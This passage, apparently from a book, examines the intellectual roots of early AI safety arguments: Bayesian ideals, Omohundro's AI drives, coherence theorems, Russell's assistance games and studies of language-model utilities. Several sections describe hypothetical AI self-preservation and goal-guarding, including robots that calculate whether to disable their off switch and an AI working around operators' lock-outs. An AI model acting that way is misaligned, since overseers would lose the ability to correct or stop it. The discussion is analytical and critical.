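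Deep learning offers an example. In 2005 Yudkowsky made fun of AI researchers who got better results by adding noise to their programs, arguing that a program improved by random noise must have been doing something worse than random. The network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 used dropout, a method that switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step. Without it, the network fitted the peculiarities of its training photographs. In 2016 Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani interpreted dropout in Bayesian terms, as an approximation to averaging over many possible networks. Yudkowsky was right that a program improved by noise has a fault, but anyone who had taken his remark as advice would have been slower to try dropout.

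### A prior over every program

If good thinking approximates the reasoning of an ideal Bayesian, we need to know which hypotheses that reasoner considers. Ray Solomonoff, who attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name, proposed an answer in 1960 and set it out fully in 1964. His ideal reasoner considers every program a computer could run and gives a program n bits long a weight of 2^(−n). Each extra bit halves the weight, so simpler explanations start with an advantage.

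Suppose the data so far are 0101010101. One program prints "01" for ever and is 20 bits long. Another prints the same ten digits and then only zeros, and is 30 bits long because it must also specify where to change. Both fit the data, but the first has 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight of the second, so the reasoner confidently expects a 0 followed by a 1. As more digits arrive, the reasoner discards every program that has made a wrong prediction, as Bayes's rule requires.

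Solomonoff proved that this method learns any pattern that a program can generate, even one that involves chance. The error in each prediction is the difference between the probability his reasoner gives to a 1 coming next and the true probability. Over an endless sequence, the expected sum of the squared errors is at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the true probabilities. For a program of 1,000 bits, this limit is about 350. Because the sum is finite over infinitely many predictions, the errors must shrink towards zero.

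In 2000 Marcus Hutter, a physicist who had moved into AI, turned the reasoner into an agent, which he called AIXI. At step k it takes the action aₖ that gives the highest value of

Σ max Σ … max Σ [ rₖ + … + rₘ ] × Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

The r's are the rewards from now until the last step, m. Each "max" means that the agent will take its best action at a later step, and each sum before the bracket runs over the observations and rewards that might follow an action. The final sum covers all programs q that would respond to the agent's actions with everything it has seen so far, followed by the imagined future. ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. The agent plans much as in the Bellman equation, alternating between choosing the best action and averaging over what the world might do. AIXI gets the probabilities of what the world might do from its weighted list of all programs, whereas the designer of an office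 robot has to supply them.

No computer can implement either ideal. Some programs run forever without producing any more output, and Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no general method can identify them all.

A Bayesian network covers a few variables that a designer has picked, whereas each of Solomonoff's hypotheses is a program that accounts for all the data. The two approaches share Bayes's rule and little else. Solomonoff's came more than twenty years earlier and drew on the theory of computation and on philosophers' attempts to turn inductive reasoning into a logic. Mainstream AI researchers knew of it, but mostly as theory. The 2010 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook briefly describes AGI and traces the search for it to Solomonoff.

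The ideal Bayesian learner in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* belongs to this line. It starts with a prior over all possible worlds, and Bostrom explains that one way to measure a world's simplicity is the length of the shortest program that generates a complete description of it. He turns the learner into an agent by adding a utility function over possible worlds and a rule to take the action with the highest expected utility. But when he discusses the ideal's uses, he moves closer to Pearl's view of Bayesian methods as modelling tools. Researchers who treat their problems as Bayesian inference, he says, can share better algorithms across vision, robotics and genetics. Within a few pages he supports Bayesian inference both as an ideal of reasoning and as a practical tool, and a reader could easily assume that the field's engineers had been working towards Solomonoff's reasoner.

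### Objections to the ideal

Bayes's rule only redistributes belief among the hypotheses the agent started with, such as the 63 diseases on Pathfinder's fixed list. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, but an agent considers only two possibilities, 50% and 80%. After 70 heads in 100 flips, the odds in favour of 80% have grown by a factor of about 224. After a thousand flips the agent will be practically certain that the coin lands heads 80% of the time, because the rule has no step for adding a third possibility.

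Solomonoff's answer is to include every program from the start, but then the sum cannot be computed. A designer therefore has to choose between a set of hypotheses that may leave out the truth and one that is too large to use. Models with infinitely many parameters lie between these extremes, and statisticians use them when they do not know what form the answer takes. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed in 1986 that with some priors a Bayesian who uses such a model may never reach the truth, however much data arrives. The critic of Yudkowsky's ideal accepts that a carefully chosen prior usually avoids this, but points out that statisticians choose such a prior for its long-run performance, which is a frequentist standard.

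Bayesians in AI had noticed that the amount of calculation required raises a deeper problem. In *The Bounded Bayesian*, first presented in 1992, Laskey (2013) starts from the fact that real agents use small models that they know to be inadequate. The usual arguments for probability apply to an agent whose beliefs about everything are coherent, so Laskey asks what justifies using probability in a small model, and what theory should govern the choice among models.

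Laskey offers a partial answer, in which an agent holds just two models at a time, its current one and a rival. After each forecast it compares their posterior probabilities, keeps the better model, and picks a new rival. Laskey proves that if one of the available models is correct and the agent returns to every model infinitely often, its forecasts will approach those of the correct model. She notes that this behaviour resembles the history of science, with long periods of small adjustments and an occasional sudden change to a very different theory. A crude search can therefore approximate an ideal that the agent could never compute. But the agent has to remember all past data, and if it may forget, the proof also has to assume that the world is not changing. Laskey adds that real forecasters "cannot wait until infinity", and her theorem does not show how good their forecasts will be in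 the near term.

In *Against strong bayesianism*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo goes further and rejects the ideal Bayesian as a guide to how minds work, though he accepts Bayesian statistics. He borrows from the philosopher Ned Block an imaginary machine called Blockhead, which consists only of a huge table of responses. Suppose the table lists the best action for every sequence of inputs that takes less than a million years to observe. Blockhead would then act as a perfect superintelligence would for a million years, but nobody would study it to learn about intelligence, because it only looks things up. Ngo thinks the ideal Bayesian is similar, because it simulates every possible universe and rules out those that do not fit the evidence. In his view, this is a different activity from thinking, though it gives the same answers when computing power is unlimited.

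David Chapman, a former AI researcher, objects to the ideal on different grounds. Jaynes presented probability theory as an extension of logic, but Chapman replies that it extends only the simplest kind, which joins whole statements with "and", "or" and "not". Cox's theorem does not cover statements that use "every" and "some", such as "every patient has some relative with the gene", which are common in science. Researchers, Russell among them, have since built programming languages that combine probabilities with statements about objects and their relations, but they had to invent the combination, which did not follow from Cox's theorem.

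The usual reply to Ngo is that a standard can be worth knowing even if nobody can meet it, as with the Carnot engine. I find this only half convincing. By Carnot's theorem, an engine that works between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn at most half of its heat into work, so anyone can measure how far a real engine falls short. We have such a number for belief only if somebody can list the hypotheses and calculate the exact posterior. Nobody can do that for Einstein, but it is easy for small artificial worlds, which researchers have used to test neural networks.

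### What trained networks represent

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to predict the next symbol in sequences from a hidden Markov model. Such a model moves among hidden states and emits a symbol at every step. An ideal observer of this process keeps a belief state over the hidden states, as a robot in a POMDP does.

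One example is a process that repeats 0, then 1, then a random choice of 0 or 1. An observer who has seen no digits gives each of the three positions in the cycle a probability of 1/3, and so expects a 0 next with probability 1/2. After the observer sees a 1 and then a 0, Bayes's rule leaves two equally likely possibilities, that the next digit is either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The probability of a 0 is still 1/2, but the next digit will now reveal the exact position in the cycle, which the first digit could not have done. Two belief states can therefore give the same prediction for the next digit but different predictions for later ones.

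The first main experiment used a process with three hidden states and three symbols. Its possible belief states, plotted as points in a triangle, form a fractal. Shai and colleagues looked for this pattern in the 64 numbers that the trained network holds at its final layer. They calculated the ideal observer's beliefs for each input and used linear regression to test whether weighted sums of the network's numbers could reproduce them. The fractal appeared, and it became clearer as training went on. A regression fitted to a fifth of the data also worked on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, all the points collapsed to the centre, so the pattern was not produced by the regression itself.

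In a second process, many of the 36 belief states lead to the same prediction for the next symbol. A network that stored only that prediction could not distinguish these states, but the trained network did. The distances between its internal representations closely matched the distances between ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and poorly matched the distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). This time the pattern appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers.

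Nobody had programmed these networks to represent probabilities of hidden states, so the result supports a modest version of the law claim. The support is limited, partly because a theorem guarantees that the best possible predictor keeps this information in some form, and the networks had become good predictors. The theorem does not guarantee a form that a simple weighted sum can read, though, and someone has hand-built a transformer that solves the second task without one. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network arrives at the beliefs by anything like Bayesian updating. Their processes had at most five hidden states, and they expect a model of natural language to need compression, because there would be more possible states than numbers available to store them.

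*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reported the same thing in ordinary language models. The team gave six openly available models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov processes, 30 of which the team had designed. The models received no further training, so they had to work out each process from the sequence. The weighted sums recovered the ideal observer's beliefs with a best R² of between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process. The team then changed the part of the activity that represented the belief. The models predicted about as well as before when it was replaced with the right belief, but much worse when it was replaced with an unrelated one. So the models use this information, but not all of it. The predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, were typically about as accurate as those of a simple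 method that uses only the last three to five letters, although its internal activity contained enough information to do better. The smallest model often did no better than a method that uses one letter.

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) also reports similar belief states, with similar effects on the output, in two sizes of a Qwen model. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), a model was trained on text in which a hidden variable with eight states influenced the wording. The model's beliefs about that variable were a noisier version of the ideal observer's.

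This falls short of the coherent agent the safety writers described. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), which surveys this research, mentions a 2024 warning that a model can pass the usual tests for an internal picture of the world and still track its state inconsistently. For example, a model should have the same expectations about a taxi's next turn whichever route brought the taxi to a corner, but a model that gets most turns right may not. Balcells and colleagues also read the beliefs from the models' internal activity without asking the models to state them. A model could track three hidden states almost perfectly and still, when asked, give both rain and a dry day a probability of 0.6.

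### Which claim was ordinary

The tool claim was common by the late 1990s, at least among researchers working on reasoning under uncertainty. The ideal claim was common in a wider circle but more disputed. *Can Bayesian models of cognition show that we are epistemically rational* gives it as the meaning of "Bayesianism" in philosophy of science and epistemology, and decision analysts had built their profession on it. In AI, Cheeseman defended it, while Kyburg and Minsky, for different reasons, did not see why a good reasoner should follow it in practice.

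The claim that Bayesian reasoning is a law of thought was not a mainstream view. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2005 that his reasoning did not represent the unanimous consensus of Bayesian researchers, "At least, not yet." Laskey, a Bayesian writing for other Bayesians, took it as generally agreed that people, the best examples of intelligence we have, are not Bayesians, and treated the role of decision theory in building intelligent agents as an open question. Even scientists who model the mind with Bayes's rule rarely state plainly that their models show people to be rational. Cheeseman's similar-sounding slogan, that probability is all one needs, was advice to engineers about what to use, whereas Yudkowsky claimed to describe what every successful mind already does.

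The claim that Yudkowsky's view was idiosyncratic is largely right on this point. He took the ideal from Jaynes and turned it into a statement about all minds, which went well beyond what AI researchers were saying. But this statement did not commit him to any particular kind of machine. A neural network that nobody designed to hold beliefs can satisfy it, and the small transformers partly do. Anyone who expected AGI to contain Pearl's tables of probabilities was relying instead on the more ordinary claim about a modelling tool.

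## Goals: the utility function as a separate part of the machine

Boutilier and colleagues made coffee worth three times as much as mail in a problem they set up for one office robot. Any engineer who uses expected utility has to choose such numbers, and they apply only to the task at hand. The early safety writers turned this convention into a prediction that any sufficiently advanced AI, regardless of who built it or how, would act as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function and would protect that function from change.

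The safety writers did not claim that the AI of their day was already like this. A note in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a paper from Yudkowsky's institute, explains that the paper is about a future design whose utility function gives value to states of the world, not the reinforcement learners of the time, which only maximise expected reward. Such a learner might seize control of its own reward signal, and might never become superintelligent, because it has no model of itself to protect or improve. The safety writers therefore needed an argument that AGI would have a utility function over states of the world, and the main one was Omohundro's.

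### Omohundro's premises

In his Memphis lecture, based on his paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro reasoned roughly as follows:

1. A powerful AI takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is.
2. One such action is to improve its own program, because a better program helps for the rest of its existence.
3. A careless change could also corrupt its goal for the rest of its existence, so it will first work out exactly what the goal is.
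4. An agent that does not act as if it maximised expected utility can lose resources and gain nothing by its own standards.
5. A self-improving AI will look for such weaknesses in itself and remove them.

He thought that attempts to forbid self-improvement would fail. If the operators lock the AI out of its own code, it can build another program to do the work. If they give it a revulsion against changing itself, it will treat the revulsion as another obstacle to get around.

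Omohundro's traveller loses fuel by going in circles, and a trader can exploit the same kind of circular preferences with a *money pump*. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a cent each time to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A and $10, and the trader makes it three offers.

| Offer | Agent now has | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| C in exchange for A and 1 cent | C | $9.99 |
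| B in exchange for C and 1 cent | B | $9.98 |
| A in exchange for B and 1 cent | A | $9.97 |

The agent is back where it started and 3 cents poorer, although it wanted every trade. After 333 rounds it has one cent left. An agent with utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C would refuse the first offer, and the trader would get nothing.

This simple pump works only on an agent that doesn't look ahead. Suppose the agent knows all three offers in advance, and each is made only if it accepted the one before. It can see that if it holds B it will pay to return to A, so accepting the second offer means ending up with A and 3 cents less. It would rather keep C. It therefore accepts the first offer and refuses the second, having paid one cent for something it prefers to A. Philosophers have designed cleverer sequences to exploit agents with foresight, and Johan Gustafsson collects and improves them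 in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022).

Omohundro expected an AI to remove such weaknesses more thoroughly than people or companies do, as long as the repairs did not take too many resources. Competition pushes people and companies to fix only the mistakes that rivals are currently exploiting, whereas an AI that studies its own code can look for every possible mistake.

Even if all this is right, it shows only that the AI will *act* like a maximiser, as the five-setting counter for the tiger problem does. Omohundro expects the AI to store an explicit utility function as a separate part because a program about to rewrite itself needs a clear statement of what the new version is for. This was a new argument for separate utilities, which textbook agents have because their designers find them convenient.

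### Why the chess robot guards its goal

Suppose a robot's utility is the number of chess games it wins, and it expects to win 1,000 more. Someone offers to change its utility function so that it values checkers equally, after which it would win 500 games of each. The changed robot would count that as 1,000, but the present robot makes the decision, and its present function counts only the 500 chess games, so it refuses.

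Omohundro allowed for exceptions, all of which he considered rare. A utility function could refer to itself, for instance by giving value to the time during which it is set to zero. An AI short of memory might delete parts of its function it never expects to use. An AI in a conflict might add a desire for revenge and show it to its opponent, because a threat it wants to carry out is a better deterrent. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he adds that a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products if it would otherwise be shut down.

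How the designer words the goal also matters. If the robot's utility is the value of an internal register that counts its wins, the best policy is to raise that value directly and never play. Tampering with the register would not raise its utility if that utility depended on the games it actually won.

Self-protection follows from the same kind of calculation. Say the robot thinks there is a 5% chance that its operators will switch it off today, and that disabling the switch would take as long as ten games. It can expect 950 wins if it leaves the switch alone and 990 if it disables it. If the risk were 0.5%, it would expect 995 wins by leaving the switch alone, so it would do that. To protect itself this way, the robot must know what the switch does and have some way of disabling it. It must also care about later games, since a robot that values only the game in progress has much less to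 lose by being switched off.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, argued that a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to avoid being turned off, since it cannot play when it is off. He reported that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood this. The argument requires a lasting goal and some foresight, but no theorem about expected utility, so the danger would remain even if the money-pump argument failed.

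The sentence also assumes a certain kind of goal. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will* objects that an agent can maximise a utility function without trying to take over the world, because utility need not depend only on resources or material things. For example, a designer could give value only to games played while the operators remain free to stop the robot. This is mathematically correct, but safety writers reply that nobody knows how to write such a function so that a very capable machine finds no loophole in it.

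### Any intelligence with any goal

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) proposes the *orthogonality thesis*, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. This answers people who hear about a superintelligence obsessed with chess and often object that a truly intelligent machine would see how pointless this is. The paper also proposes *instrumental convergence*, a general form of Omohundro's drives, which holds that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means, such as survival and resources.

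For the machines in the planning literature, the orthogonality thesis is close to obvious. If the designer reverses the sign of every reward, value iteration solves the office robot's problem equally well, and the robot avoids delivering coffee as skillfully as it would have delivered it. Anyone who pictures AGI as a bigger version of this machine will accept the thesis almost at once, but it will not convince someone who thinks that a sufficiently wise being would discover what is good and be moved by it.

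The thesis shows that strange combinations of goals and abilities are possible, not that they are likely, and how much it matters depends on how people build the machine. A designer who writes the utility function directly can choose any goal. A language model acquires its abilities and its apparent values from the same text, so some combinations may be far more common than others, though the common ones aren't guaranteed to be safe.

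### Must a capable AI be coherent?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to an agent whose preferences satisfy four conditions:

- *Completeness*: for any two options, it prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of C is small enough, and will keep B when the chance of C is large enough.
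- *Independence*: a preference for A over B survives if both are mixed with the same chance of some third thing.

The prediction therefore requires that violating any of these conditions makes an agent exploitable, that an AGI will not be exploitable, and that learning that something maximises expected utility is informative. Bales rejects all three claims but thinks a weaker version of the argument may still hold.

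The first failure is easiest to see with continuity. An AI might refuse to accept any risk of a human death in exchange for an ordinary benefit. It would pay a cent to remove a one-in-ten chance of a death, or even a one-in-a-billion chance. No trader can guarantee this AI a loss, since the cent always buys something it values, though some people would call its choices foolish. Gustafsson likewise claims compelling money pumps only for the other three conditions. Building such an AI is also not obviously a bad idea.

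Bales questions whether an AGI would avoid exploitation, starting with the example of a company board. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, while Bob ranks them X, Y, Z and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. By majority vote the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, which is the pattern a money pump needs. Companies face strong competition and many still decide by majority vote, so this weakness can't cost them much. To exploit it, a trader has to know the board's preferences and control the goods, and a dishonest trader will usually find fraud easier. Removing every inconsistency also takes effort that could go into, say, understanding financial markets, and full consistency over a detailed model of the world takes more computation than any machine has.

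Omohundro already conceded part of this with his condition about expense. The disagreement is over how much pressure remains after counting that expense. Bales reasonably answers that the pressure is real but limited, and that it should push an AGI towards consistency mostly in situations that it often meets and that others can profit from. He also thinks that a capable AI might not repair its own circular preferences, because an AI that prefers C to A would not want a successor that would pay to exchange C for A.

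The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes a sharper objection in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Safety writers often cited theorems supposedly showing that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility must follow some strategy that is worse by its own standards. Thornley examined these theorems and found that none shows this. Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Savage's deals with exploitation. The betting theorems do, but they constrain only beliefs, not preferences, so coherent probabilities have a firmer basis than a coherent utility function. He traces the mistake to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro overlooked completeness and continuity.

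Completeness is the condition that people most easily take for granted. Thornley's example is an agent that has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. The agent may still have no preference if somebody adds a dollar to the egg. An indifferent agent would then prefer the egg with the dollar, so this agent isn't indifferent. It has what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*, and no utility function can represent its preferences.

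A trader might try to exploit this gap in the agent's preferences. The agent owns the egg and, preferring neither item, swaps it for the album. The trader then offers to return the egg in exchange for the album and a dollar. The agent has no preference here either, so it may accept and end up with its egg and a dollar less. But it can protect itself by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It gave up the egg, so it refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album. This rule never makes it act against a preference.

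Defenders of the coherence argument reply that a trader can always swap the incomparable goods in whichever direction completes the cycle. This works against an agent that ignores its history, but not against one that follows the rule. They could also argue that, over time, such an agent turns down so many options that its choices eventually resemble those of an agent with a complete ranking. That reply is better, but it is a claim about how the agent will tend to behave, not a theorem. A follow-up post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states the disputed claim precisely and proves it false in general.

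Thornley has proposed giving an AI a preferential gap between running for a short time and running for a long time, so that it would not give up resources to delay its own shutdown.

### What counts as maximising

The remaining difficulty is that the requirement to maximise expected utility may be too easy to satisfy. Bales describes an agent that trades an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. A utility function can fit this behaviour perfectly, even though it looks like the money pump, if the agent likes apples best at noon, bananas at one o'clock, carrots at two and apples again at three. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made the general point in 2018 that for any behaviour, even a robot's constant twitching, one can write down a utility function that gives value to exactly that behaviour.

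So the theorem can predict an AI's behavior, such as seizing resources, only when combined with an assumption about which utility functions are likely. The safety writers assumed that an AI would have goals about the outside world, with no limit of time or place, such as winning as many chess games as possible. Bales suggests ways to support such an assumption, such as arguing that successful agents tend to have simple goals or studying the systems that current training methods produce. He also wonders whether the expected-utility model adds anything once we know that much about an AI's goals.

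Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, questioned whether advanced AI would have such goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Bostrom's institute, he observes that people build AI systems for particular tasks and increasingly automate the building. He argues that a large collection of these services could translate, design chips, write software and invent further services, and together do anything an AGI could. Each service would stop when it finished its task, and none would need a lasting goal that covered the whole collection.

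The usual reply is that customers want more than separate services. A company that has to assign and check every step of a project will pay for a system that takes on the whole project, and developers have since moved in that direction. A collection of services that runs projects unsupervised may also act like one agent, even if no single service does. Even so, Drexler's model shows that extrapolating from the AI industry could lead to a very different picture from Omohundro's.

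### Russell and the standard model

Stuart Russell accepts much of the safety writers' argument, but in *Human Compatible* he blames the standard model, the assumption of a fixed objective that the 2020 textbook gave up. He finds the same model in control theory, which minimises a cost, in statistics, which minimises a loss, and in economics. The model is dangerous because people are bad at stating what they want. A robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't fetch anything once it is off. It also has no reason to care about anything the objective leaves out.

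Russell's view is important evidence about where the safety writers' picture came from, because he located the danger in the definition that his own textbook had taught. It isn't independent evidence, since he had read the safety writers before he reached this view. But he was as well placed as anyone to object if they had misread the textbook, and he concluded that the drive for self-protection follows from the ordinary model.

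Russell's alternative, described in the 2020 textbook, is a machine that has to learn what people want. He and his colleagues call this an *assistance game*, in which a person and a machine share one payoff but only the person knows what it is.

An example shows why the uncertainty helps. A robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +30 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −20. It can go ahead, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the owner decide whether to switch it off.

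| Choice | Expected value to the owner |
|---|---|
| Go ahead | 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 20 = 10 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Propose and wait | 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18 |

The robot waits because the owner will stop the plan only if it is bad, so the robot learns from the owner's decision whether the plan is good. It has no reason to disable the switch. If it were already certain that the plan was good, however, waiting would gain it nothing. And if the owner makes the wrong decision a third of the time, waiting is worth only 9.3, and the robot goes ahead without asking. A machine that wrongly thinks it understands people better than they do would therefore behave much like the coffee robot.

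Today's developers also set an objective when they train a neural network, but it does not become a part of the network that anyone can read or edit. Researchers therefore have to find out by experiment what goals, if any, the trained system pursues.

### Do language models have utilities?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for utility functions in 23 language models. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible states of the world, from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed a model two at a time, asked which it would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, and so obtained the probability that the model chooses x over y. Then they fitted a bell curve to each outcome, with a mean μ for its utility and a variance σ² for how much that utility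 fluctuates:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the means are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The larger the model, the better a single set of utilities predicted choices that the team had not used in the fitting. In the largest models, preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle less than 1% of the time, compared with a quarter of the time if a model chose at random. Larger models also came closer to the expected-utility rule, valuing a gamble at about the average of its possible results, even when they had to supply the probabilities themselves, as in a comparison involving the winner of a future election. When the team asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility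 more than 60% of the time.

Nobody wrote these utilities into the models, so Omohundro was right that systems built without a utility function can come to behave somewhat as if they had one. But he expected this to happen because systems would rewrite themselves to avoid money pumps, which these models did not do. Mazeika and colleagues suspect the utilities come from training data, because large models from different developers have similar ones.

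Some of the values were disturbing. The team gave the models descriptions of different quantities of goods, such as the lives of people from different countries, and found that GPT-4o would exchange about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more averse to futures in which their present preferences had reversed, which resembles Omohundro's goal preservation, although the team found no sign that models act on this aversion. The results on power fit his argument less well, because most larger models disliked outcomes that gave them coercive power, while Omohundro expected an AI to take resources regardless of who was harmed.

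The exchange rates need particular caution. They are calculated by assuming that the utility of N lives is a × ln(N) + b, where a and b depend on the country. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them depends on the difference in b divided by a. A ratio of ten to one can therefore mean either that a model strongly favours one country or that it hardly responds to the number of lives, so a tiny preference produces a large ratio.

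The method also gave models no way to decline to choose. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that the main findings did not replicate when models could say they were indifferent. Hadfield-Menell had worked out the theory of assistance games with Russell. In opinion surveys, the same team found that reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. A forced choice can detect a faint leaning but is poor at distinguishing it from a conviction.

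Newer studies agree that models can be consistent, but disagree about how much this means. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models and four subjects, including religions, animals and countries. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices on average, and never less than 88.9%. But the researchers found a gap between the utilities and the models' behaviour when they tested whether these preferences also motivate the models. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose actions with uncertain results. Preferences inferred from those choices described their behaviour much better than the preferences the models stated.

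Language models' moral choices are less orderly. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on sets of dilemmas that varied in severity and order. In 36 of 60 sets, a model's choices fitted one ranking of moral principles, but in only 8 did the model follow that ranking at least 90% of the time. GPT-5.2 did best, with choices that fitted one ranking in 10 of its 12 sets and followed it at least 90% of the time in 6. No model was consistent in all its sets, so the ranking depended partly on how the dilemmas were presented.

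*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested models against von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. Models that reason at length before answering satisfied the conditions more often than models that answer at once, which often failed. Asked to choose between a sure sum and a gamble, a reasoning model called Qwen3 switched to the gamble almost exactly where its average payoff overtook the sure sum. This gives some support to the idea that longer reasoning makes an agent more coherent. But when the team prompted models to feel mild fear, the models never gambled. Qwen3's fitted utility for money also changed, so its utility function depended on the prompt as well as the model.

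Qwen3 also strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to a bet with unknown odds. Someone who prefers the known chance whichever colour of ball wins is acting as if red and black were each less than 50% likely in the unknown urn. No single set of probabilities allows this, because one of the two colours must come up.

Developers may be able to train models to be coherent instead of waiting for coherence to appear. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Andrews, an economist at MIT, describes other researchers' money pumps and sure-loss bets that work against language models, and proposes using such failures as a training signal. A program would prompt a model for the probabilities of related events, calculate the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked, and train the model to bring that figure to zero. A model that assigned a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to a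 dry day would have a penalty of 10 cents. Similar tests exist for choices among goods and for risky investments.

Omohundro thought an AI would make these repairs to itself, but under Andrews's proposal its developers would make them, without needing people to judge the answers. The penalty falls to zero for any consistent set of beliefs and goals. Andrews warns that a model could pass every test and still have a terrible prior and utility function, so developers would need other methods to choose its goals.

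## Design: intelligence built from understood principles

Pathfinder's builders could trace its early misdiagnoses to zero probabilities in its tables and replace those values. Nobody can repair a neural network that way. The one that won the 2012 ImageNet contest had about 60 million adjustable numbers, none of which individually represents a fact that an expert could check.

The early safety writers often pictured an AGI that its makers would understand roughly as well as Heckerman understood Pathfinder. This picture can be a prediction that the first AGI will come from a worked-out theory of intelligence, or a recommendation that nobody should build AGI without one. The success of neural networks is strong evidence against the prediction, but it doesn't refute the recommendation, and someone who accepts the recommendation will find that success alarming.

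### Neither logic nor neural networks

In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that people who heard he worked on AI often asked him whether he built neural networks or expert systems. He compared the question to "Are you a good witch or a bad witch?"

He thought little of the older symbolic AI, which reasons with written statements such as "all humans are mortal". He wrote that logic is good for checking that each step of an argument preserves truth. But in these programs the word "human" was only a label, and only the person who typed it understood what it meant. He believed such systems would never produce general intelligence, even on a computer the size of the moon.

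Yudkowsky's account of neural networks was more respectful than his reputation suggests. He started with the perceptron of 1957, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and switches on if the sum exceeds a threshold t. It can't learn to switch on when exactly one of two inputs is on. To do that, each weight would have to exceed t, and t can't be negative because the perceptron has to stay off when both inputs are off. The two weights together would then also exceed t, so the perceptron would switch on when both inputs are on. Minsky and Seymour Papert published this limitation in 1969, and by Yudkowsky's account it stopped research on neural networks for ten years.

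Networks with several layers can solve the problem, but researchers first needed a way to train them. They found backpropagation, which calculates how much a small change in each weight would change the final error. Suppose an input of 1 is multiplied by a weight of 2 and then by a weight of 3, which gives 6, and the right answer is 5. The squared error is 1. A small increase in the first weight raises the output by three times as much, and a small increase in the second raises it by twice as much, so the first weight should change more. Lowering the weights to 1.94 and 2.96 gives an output of 5.74 and cuts the squared error to 0.55. A real network has many such chains and applies a nonlinear function to each sum, because without it several layers can do no more than one.

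Yudkowsky thought this was deeper mathematics than anything in symbolic AI, but he complained that enthusiasts had marketed neural networks as a revolt against logic and order, so that every failure of logical AI seemed to count in favour of neural networks. Those failures don't show that AI should abandon logic, just as a computer that stops working when unplugged doesn't show that an ideal computer should run without electricity. He added that neural networks had themselves failed to produce real AI for thirty years.

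Bayesian networks were his main example of an approach that fits neither camp. Like neural networks, they are parallel, probabilistic and able to learn from data. Like logic, they come with proofs, since their answers follow from the axioms of probability. He described them as "simply a different point in the space of algorithms" and did not say that AGI would be a Bayesian network.

His other example was a neural network. He had seen a robot learn to run within about a minute, using some twenty artificial neurons that its builders had modelled on biology. Each neuron had its own name and equation, and the builders knew how the whole system worked. He was delighted with it. So he judged machines by whether their makers understood them, and a neural network could meet that standard.

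At a conference around that time, someone told Yudkowsky that Google's translation program was a triumph for the messy approach to AI, because it could translate Arabic although nobody on the team spoke it. Yudkowsky replied that this was no more significant than Deep Blue's programmers being poor chess players, and that the method was probably Bayesian. He asked Peter Norvig, who was there, and Norvig said the team had started with a real Bayesian calculation and then taken a couple of steps away from it.

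Translators of this type score each candidate English sentence by multiplying the probability that someone would write it in English by the probability that it would be translated into the given Arabic text. Engineers found that translations improved when they weighted the two probabilities unequally, which Bayes's rule does not allow. Yudkowsky remarked that the original calculation was probably not exact either, since it would have assumed conditional independence where there was none. Norvig answered with the punchline of an old joke, saying that they had established what kind of algorithm it was and were "just haggling over the price".

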